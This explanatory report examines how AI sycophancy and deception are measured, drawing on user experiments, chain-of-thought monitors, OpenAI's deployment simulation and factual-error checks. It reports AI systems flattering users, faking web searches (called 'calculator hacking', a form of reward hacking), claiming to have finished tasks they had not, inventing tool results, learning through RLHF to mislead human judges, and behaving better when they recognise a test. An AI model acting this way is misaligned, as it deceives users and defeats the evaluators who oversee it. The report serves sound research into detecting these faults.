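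Live trials catch some faults of this type. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots with invented personalities, testing most new versions on live users and measuring the results over a week. Version 12 had been trained too hard to score well on a model that predicted which answers people would prefer. On user conversations, this model scored the new version's answers above the old one's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any release, but in the live test active users engaged with the chatbots 2.9% less. The version also overused emojis. The live trial exposed the fault because users disliked the result. If they had enjoyed it, the trial would have confirmed the automated score and missed the fault.

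A longer trial would help only if users eventually tire of flattery. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but HH had already done well at bringing users back each day, which at least partly measures that. People may come back because a chatbot is useful or because they have become attached to it. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish which caused which, but it makes heavy use a doubtful sign of good answers.

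A rating of any length would also not show the company why people liked an answer. OpenAI admits that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show how sycophantic the model was. Someone has to read the answers and look for sycophancy to find that out. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether people knowingly prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones.

### New rules and a score for flattery

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block launches over behaviour problems, including personality, hallucination and deception, based on qualitative judgements even when A/B tests looked good. This policy would have stopped the April update. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its review, announce even subtle updates, and consider a trial phase in which volunteers could comment directly. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, unlike users who only click thumbs-down, but people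 who sign up to test a chatbot are unlikely to be typical users.

The first published measurements appeared in August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the new model. OpenAI says it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages that OpenAI chose because they could elicit flattery, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. The card doesn't define the scale, and the messages weren't a sample of typical use, so 0.145 does not mean that 14.5% of GPT-4o's ordinary answers were sycophantic.

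The company also measured sycophancy in a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This is better evidence because the conversations were real and nobody had chosen them for difficulty. But the card gives only the relative change, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%. It also gives no figure for HH, so readers can't tell how far the April update departed from the norm.

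OpenAI also recreated a problem it had had with thumbs ratings when it used the sycophancy score as a reward. If the same grader, or a similar one, was used for both training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. The card doesn't specify whether the graders were independent. There is some outside support for a real improvement, since a Stanford psychiatrist who worked on a comparison of the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though that is a different skill from withholding praise.

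This time, some users disliked the version that scored better, GPT-5. They complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI then let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

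### Sycophancy in the 2026 system cards

The safety section of OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has no sycophancy score, and the contents list of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes no sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI may still run one internally, but outsiders can't check whether the improvement of 2025 has lasted.

The closest regular measurement is of emotional reliance, which only partly overlaps with sycophancy. A chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging the user to rely on the chatbot emotionally. In the test, a program plays a difficult user in a long conversation, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on this test.

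The July card comes closer in some tests of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In these tests, a patient proposes a diagnosis or a user suggests the answer to a moral question, and a monitor checks the reasoning for signs that the suggestion influenced the model. OpenAI reports how well the monitor does, but readers can't learn from this how often the model gives in.

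In August 2026, OpenAI again had to decide whether to release a model when the evidence conflicted. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for new default models in ChatGPT, reports that the share of acceptable messages in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous default to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. This time, the favourable evidence was about how the model behaved rather than how much people liked it, as in April 2025. But the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and a trial on ordinary traffic may contain too few conversations like theirs to reveal the same decline.

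## Experiments on whether users approve of less reliable answers

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI. But users don't always rate truthful answers higher. A test group approved of the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, though outsiders can't tell what those users noticed or why they liked it. In an experiment, researchers can control how an assistant behaves, ask people what they think of it, and check its answers separately.

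### Four assistants built on one model

Naveed and Fain gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different personas by changing only its system prompt. The objective persona was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position under pressure unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic persona looked for reasons to agree and raised concerns very gently. The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement first even when the facts were against it. The baseline had no persona prompt.

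The researchers then gave all four models a series of published tests. In the hardest, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions and argued for wrong or different ones. In another, the model read two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side, and the researchers counted how often it told both writers that they were not at fault.

In the first user study, 200 paid participants each discussed three policy proposals with one persona. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two rows of the table give each persona's lead over the objective persona, after statistical adjustment.

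| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge, no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Clears both sides of the same quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Lead in respect (points) | – | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
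| Lead in satisfaction (points) | – | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The four personas would have scored equally on an ordinary offline evaluation of general knowledge, because their accuracy differed only when someone argued back. A company that didn't test for this would have had no internal warning to weigh against users' approval.

The objective persona came last for respect and satisfaction, and participants trusted it about half a point less than the baseline, though its average respect rating was still 3.66 out of 5. The two sycophantic personas did not beat the baseline on any of these ratings. After adjustment, the baseline matched them on respect and was slightly ahead on satisfaction. With about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point, but there is no sign that extra flattery raised ratings much. Participants seem to have rated the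 assistant lower for pushing back. The baseline did this fairly little, agreeing with the user's stated view between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral.

This doesn't show that people approve of wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. No participant saw the hard-sycophantic persona abandon a correct fact, and opinions on the four-day week can't be scored as right or wrong. The prompts also changed the assistant's manner along with its willingness to agree, so participants may have rated the objective persona lower because of how it disagreed. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limits.

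Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, but the overall test for this effect was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Losing some confidence in a weakly supported opinion may be useful, but users probably don't experience it as good service.

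In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. Each person got feedback from one persona and revised their drafts. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the rest. An AI grader scored every draft from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had given the feedback. Scores rose by about 0.3 points overall, and the final versions did not differ significantly between personas. The largest adjusted difference from the baseline was 0.04 points. For emails this simple, choosing the more flattering assistant would not have measurably lowered a user's score.

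### Three explanations

Users may approve of a faulty answer for at least three reasons. They may be unable to detect the error. They may detect it but care more about the assistant's tone. Or they may be rating something other than accuracy, such as whether the assistant understood them.

The remedy depends on why users approve of less reliable answers. If they can't detect errors, giving them better sources or a second opinion might make their ratings more accurate. If they are rating something other than reliability, the company could ask them a more specific question. If they knowingly put tone ahead of reliability, neither remedy would help much, and the company would have to decide whether to give users the answers they approve of.

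### When people try to find the errors and fail

The most direct evidence on whether people detect errors comes from judges whose only job was to find them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from human ratings, usually as predicted by a reward model. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

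The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. On questions about passages, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For faulty programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. A preference for a pleasant tone can't easily explain this, because the researchers asked judges only about correctness and paid them for judging it correctly. The time limit explains part of it, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words) and few people can read that much carefully in three minutes.

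Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since disputed the training results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86–88% of examples, and that the reward model never saw the passage. Under those conditions a model can still learn to sound right, even though it has little chance of learning to answer correctly. They reran one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose.

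Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026). They argued that popular training software often truncates text, and that real judges have no time to check long documents either. The second point is a fair defence of using a reward model without access to the passage, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model that answers the question.

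The rerun used no human judges, so it can't show how often people would accept Llama 3.1's wrong answers. The critique also doesn't affect the results from before the disputed training, when judges who were paid to be right still accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs. The programming result also looks more reliable than the others. About a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

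*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between approval and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements. These results don't distinguish between the three explanations, because a high satisfaction score doesn't show whether the evaluator noticed the misleading language.

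In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied detection among people using a chatbot to complete a task. They asked 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two faulty programs for training models, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots were built on GPT-4.1 and behaved much alike, except that one affirmed the student's mistaken ideas and the other corrected them.

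Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's score with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a result statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet their ratings of the two for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. When interviewers asked about differences, 17 of the 24 students mentioned nothing related to sycophancy, and 12 of those had noticed no difference.

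The students could see their program's scores as they worked, so they had some evidence that the work was going badly. Some blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had done worse because their questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Students reported less improvement in the task with the sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.04). Asking users how the work went might therefore reveal a fault that asking them about the chatbot would not, although a result this marginal from 24 people needs repeating.

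### Agreement, warmth and feeling understood

Personal advice is harder to study because there is often no agreed right answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 804 people a dilemma from Reddit in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, followed by an AI reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the Reddit verdict. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

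In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were 13% more willing to use it again. But it left them more convinced that they had been right (by 62% for the Reddit dilemmas and 25% for their own conflicts) and less willing to apologise or make amends.

In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 9% is therefore the difference between a chatbot that approves of the user and one that condemns them, with no neutral chatbot for comparison. The reported figures imply that people still gave the condemning chatbot a surprisingly high quality rating of about 5 out of 7. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so the flattering answer was not necessarily the less reliable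 one.

Participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the non-sycophantic one. This suggests that many did not notice the bias, and it counts against the idea that they knowingly chose flattery over honest advice. At the end, the researchers told everyone which kind of chatbot they had used. Asking people to rate the answers again at that point would have come close to testing that idea directly.

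Half the replies in the Reddit experiment were warm and informal and half were machine-like, which also helps to separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. The later journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports that style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. A third experiment, with 801 people, found the same when participants believed a human had written the reply.

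Warmth reduced the approval gained by siding with the user. In a machine-like reply, siding with the user raised people's willingness to return by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. If the published coefficients have their usual meaning, this advantage shrank to about 0.26 points in a warm reply, and a similar advantage in moral trust disappeared. An assistant that disagrees kindly might therefore keep much of the approval that a blunt one loses. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that nearly includes no effect of warmth, but it bears on the question that Naveed and Fain could not answer about their objective persona.

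*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three assistants that had the same instructions on tone and format. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The neutral assistant needed a second AI pass to remove validating language from its replies. In one study, 500 people had a short conversation with each assistant, without labels, and chose which they would most like to continue with. The affirming assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

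People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice, so some participants evidently noticed the difference and wanted candour. In a separate study with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but about the same for practical information. This is the best evidence that people rate something other than accuracy. It also casts some doubt on the 9% advantage in "quality" that Cheng and colleagues found, since a general question about quality may partly measure how pleasant the conversation was.

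Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, giving most of them regular conversations with one of the assistants and the rest no AI. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People in the sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful throughout and felt increasingly understood. They showed no sign of tiring of the flattery, though three weeks may have been too short for that. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), a difference that ratings of the chatbot would not have shown.

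### Thumbs ratings from real conversations

Paid participants may not behave like ordinary users, so ratings from a working product are valuable. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Anthropic analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The team used an AI classifier to screen them for "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that people were persecuting them, or write all of someone's romantic messages.

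Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues reason that the ratings should have been lower if users had found this behaviour obvious and unpleasant.

The analysis has important limits. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the passage the classifier flagged. The analysis also can't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. A person in distress who receives a long, attentive reply may well give a more generous rating than someone whose code won't run. The same pattern appeared within each subject area, which weakens that objection but doesn't remove it. Disempowerment potential is a risk, so a conversation with this label did not necessarily contain a bad answer.

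The ratings are more informative when the transcript contains signs of actual harm. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, but positive ratings were much rarer when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". This difference is partly due to the classifier, which often relied on expressions of regret to identify the second group. It is still consistent with the view that people approve of a harmful answer mainly while they don't recognise the harm. Someone who regrets a message a week later has probably already left their rating, if they left one at all, so the ratings would miss that regret.

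Sharma and colleagues also tested whether this approval would carry over into training. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then scored the answers with a preference model, which estimates what people will prefer. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share that were disempowering.

### People who notice

Some users do detect sycophancy and dislike it. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, seven of the 24 students described it in some form, and one said that the chatbot "just validated my ideas". Twelve students recalled chatbots in everyday life that had contradicted themselves in order to agree, but only four of these twelve were among the seven. One of the eight who had not described sycophancy in the experiment said they would rather have a rude chatbot, because agreement made them suspicious. Evidently,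 people who know about the problem can still miss it during a difficult task.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum on ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. Many people complained about the constant praise, and some had devised their own tests for sycophancy. One user proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others pretended to be somebody else, put the same question to a rival chatbot, or noticed that the answer reversed when they reworded the question. Most of these methods require the user to know the right answer already or to spend time getting a second one, which few people will do for an ordinary question.

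Noshin and colleagues counted serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions. They searched for posts with words related to sycophancy and counted themes with word lists, so the figure is not an estimate of how many users notice it. People who never noticed the flattery had no reason to post. They also cite an experiment in which sycophancy lowered trust when the assistant was very friendly, because people found the combination insincere. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that siding with the user gained less approval when the reply was already warm.

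Other people on the forum sought affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. They come closest to fitting the explanation that users notice sycophancy but value tone more than accuracy, for which the experiments offer little direct evidence. But someone who asks for comfort and receives it has not necessarily accepted a faulty answer, and the forum posts can't show whether they would tolerate a wrong fact about their medication because the reply was kind.

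## Faults seen by the developer's monitors: OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT traffic

In late 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking, a ChatGPT model that reasons in writing before it answers, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". The fault left answers looking as they should, so suspicious users couldn't expose it by rewording a question, as they sometimes can with flattery.

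Suppose someone asks for 17.5% of £2,340, and the model replies £409.50, apparently after a search. The figure is correct, so a user who checks it will be satisfied. Only the impression that the model looked something up is false, and the user would have to inspect what it typed into the browser to discover that. A monitor flags the answer the user accepted, and both may be right, because the monitor checks how the model presented its work rather than whether the number is correct. The false impression would do more harm if the question needed a source, since people who think a model has looked something up have less reason to check the answer.

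OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training in a way its trainers did not intend. The behaviour likely arose because training gave some credit for using the search tool, regardless of what the model typed into it.

Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest that OpenAI measured for any misaligned behaviour in four GPT-5-series models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues behind OpenAI's announcement, gives rates for two later models. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 answers and GPT-5.4 in 35.2 (about one answer in 2,800). The rate for GPT-5.1 must have been much higher, because it exceeded the rate at which GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts, which was 322 per 100,000 answers.

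### Comparing the answer with the reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's reasoning and answer, and often its tool calls, and looks for mismatches between them. If the reasoning shows that a web page failed to load but the answer describes the page's contents, the monitor can flag the answer. The user sees only the answer, which reads as a confident summary.

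In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it had not finished, or made up past experiences. OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

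Tests designed to elicit deception gave much higher rates. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about them, it classed 87% of o3's answers and 9% of GPT-5's as deceptive. Few ordinary requests are impossible to answer in this way, which partly explains the lower rates in normal use.

The flags cover minor faults as well as serious ones. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them, but many of those cases had no relevant source to cite. Few users would call that deception, so the 2.1% does not measure the share of answers that seriously misled someone.

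### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision) and that it flagged 84% of the deceptive answers (its recall). If both figures also hold for real traffic, the true rate of deception is:

true rate = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

For o3 this gives 4.8% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or 4.6%, and for GPT-5 it gives 2.0%. The correction is small because the monitor's false flags and missed cases nearly cancel out. In 10,000 answers from o3, the monitor would flag 480, 91 of them wrongly, and miss 74 deceptive answers.

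This calculation is unreliable because precision depends on how common deception is in the conversations. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will have high precision if half the answers are deceptive, but low precision if almost none are. OpenAI does not report what share of its test conversations were deceptive. The test set can't have been an even split of ordinary honest and deceptive conversations, because 81% precision would then mean that the monitor flagged about 20% of honest answers, and on real traffic it flagged fewer than 5% of all answers. Either most of the test conversations were honest, or the honest ones were unusually hard to tell from deception.

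A better correction uses the false-alarm rate, *a*, which is the share of honest answers that the monitor wrongly flags:

true rate = (flag rate − *a*) ÷ (recall − *a*)

OpenAI has not published *a*, but the table gives the true rates that would follow from several values, with recall kept at 84%.

| Honest answers wrongly flagged | True rate for o3 | True rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
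| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

The estimate for GPT-5 is much more sensitive to the monitor's false alarm rate than the one for o3, because GPT-5 has fewer flags and the same number of false alarms would make up a larger share of them. If the 81% precision is right for o3, the monitor wrongly flags about 1% of its honest answers. If it does the same for GPT-5, only 55% of GPT-5's flags are correct and its true rate is about 1.4%. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 would then be larger than the published figures suggest.

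Uncertainty about recall could reverse that conclusion. OpenAI could measure recall only on deception that somebody had already identified, so the 84% doesn't cover deception that leaves no detectable trace. Recall may also differ between models. If the monitor caught only half of GPT-5's deceptive answers, the first formula would put the true rate at 3.4%, and much of the improvement over o3 would disappear. It is reasonable to conclude that deception was uncommon but far from negligible in both models, though the ratio between them is much less certain.

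### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Monitoring a released model finds faults after they have reached users. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is a five-step attempt to estimate, before release, how often such faults will occur.

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and discard the old answer and everything after it.
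2. The new model writes its own answer to that message, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each listed behaviour, and a language model counts how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the behaviour in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

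Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they pre-registered forecasts for 20 behaviours, filing them publicly before looking at the results. Eleven of the behaviours were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly forms of misrepresentation, which the grader judged with access to the model's reasoning. The table gives rates for eight of those nine, in cases per 100,000 answers.

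| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents information as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have completed a task when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
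| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Users will notice needless requests for confirmation at once, and they will eventually discover that no background work is going on. They are unlikely to notice most of the other behaviours from the answer alone. The four most common behaviours in GPT-5.4 add up to about 1% of answers, or slightly less if some answers contained more than one.

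The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of invented tool results would roughly triple, and a company could have used that forecast to work on the problem before launch. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A company relying on it would have thought that the fault had nearly disappeared.

### Whether the forecasts are useful

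Across all the models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, that means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Many behaviours change little from one model to the next, so a company could also forecast well by assuming that the old rates will continue. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average.

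OpenAI puts more weight on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because these matter most for a launch decision. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change for 8 of those 11 behaviours. But this comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for every behaviour in the group. A company also can't identify the group until after release. The simulation was closer for three of the nine behaviours that changed less.

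The simulation did better than the tests OpenAI already used for launch decisions, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 27 changes in the rate of disallowed content over three releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of them, and the older tests did so in 16. Of the 13 larger changes, the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the older tests 7. An A/B test would also show the direction if someone graded the answers, but it would require giving the new model to real users.

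Only some of the pre-registered forecasts were made before GPT-5.4 came out. The researchers filed the first set on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This protected the forecasts from hindsight, but a company deciding whether to launch would have had only the March set. That set also beat the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours and was no better on average.

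To find the cause of the large errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations again. The simulation did not reproduce the live rates, as a perfect one would have, and this mismatch accounted for most of the biggest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. Without it, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, and they have since changed that software. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, since changes in what users ask seem to matter less.

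The audit for unlisted faults has had one success. Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before release. That is encouraging, but a fault this common is easy to find. For GPT-5.4, the audit of live conversations found nothing new. This would rule out new faults in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers only if the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times in the sample.

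OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault slightly rarer than that would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. For rare but severe faults, OpenAI still relies on tests that try to provoke them.

The simulation also stops after one answer, which no user reads. It can estimate how often a monitor will flag the new model, but not whether people will object to the answer, correct it or believe it.

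### Harder for the model to recognise as a test

A model is also less likely to suspect a test in a real conversation than in a written test question. If it recognises a test, it may behave better than it would with a user, and its offline evaluation will then look better than it should. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised most of the conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

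The advantage is smaller when the model has to use many tools, because the researchers must also simulate the tools' responses. In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A judge comparing each simulated run with the original picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

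### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, the public collection that Potts and Sudhof used, could replace them. They had recent OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rate of each fault with its rate in live ChatGPT traffic.

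In the main study by Williams and colleagues, estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is impressive given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and many were very short. Tests using WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in the live product, even though no model in the original conversations had behaved that way. An outsider with WildChat and access to the tool calls might therefore have found the fault.

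Some estimates were much worse than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving tools and long tasks, including false claims about tools and about finished work. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. It is therefore better for predicting whether a fault will be common or rare than for estimating a usable rate. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would do better, the predictions were right 63.9% of the time.

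### Counting factual errors in two different samples

Unlike a pretended search, a wrong date is an error the model may not detect. Its reasoning will then contain nothing suspicious, so someone has to check the claim against an outside source. OpenAI has published such checks on two kinds of sample, which are useful for answering different questions.

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI measured factual errors in answers to prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them for errors. The table combines the figures from OpenAI's chart for individual claims and whole answers.

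| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures imply that an average answer from GPT-4o or o3 contained about one incorrect claim, counting minor errors. About one answer in five contained a major error. Users evidently encountered many factual errors in ordinary use, regardless of how many complained.

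The grader can be wrong. People who independently checked the claims it had extracted agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right about errors the people had missed. This supports using the grader, but it relies on OpenAI's own judgement of who was right. With 75% agreement, the absolute figures could be some way off. Comparisons between models are more reliable, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes with each.

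OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a different sample, made up of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. On these, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, so each answer has more chances to contain an error. Users who rely on the whole answer therefore gain very little, though those who need only one fact may benefit.

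OpenAI chose conversations that users had complained about, to concentrate on errors that were harming their experience. This is sensible, but the sample leaves out errors that users believed and errors they noticed but did not report. It also leaves out questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Convincing errors are probably the most under-represented, although users are the least protected against them.

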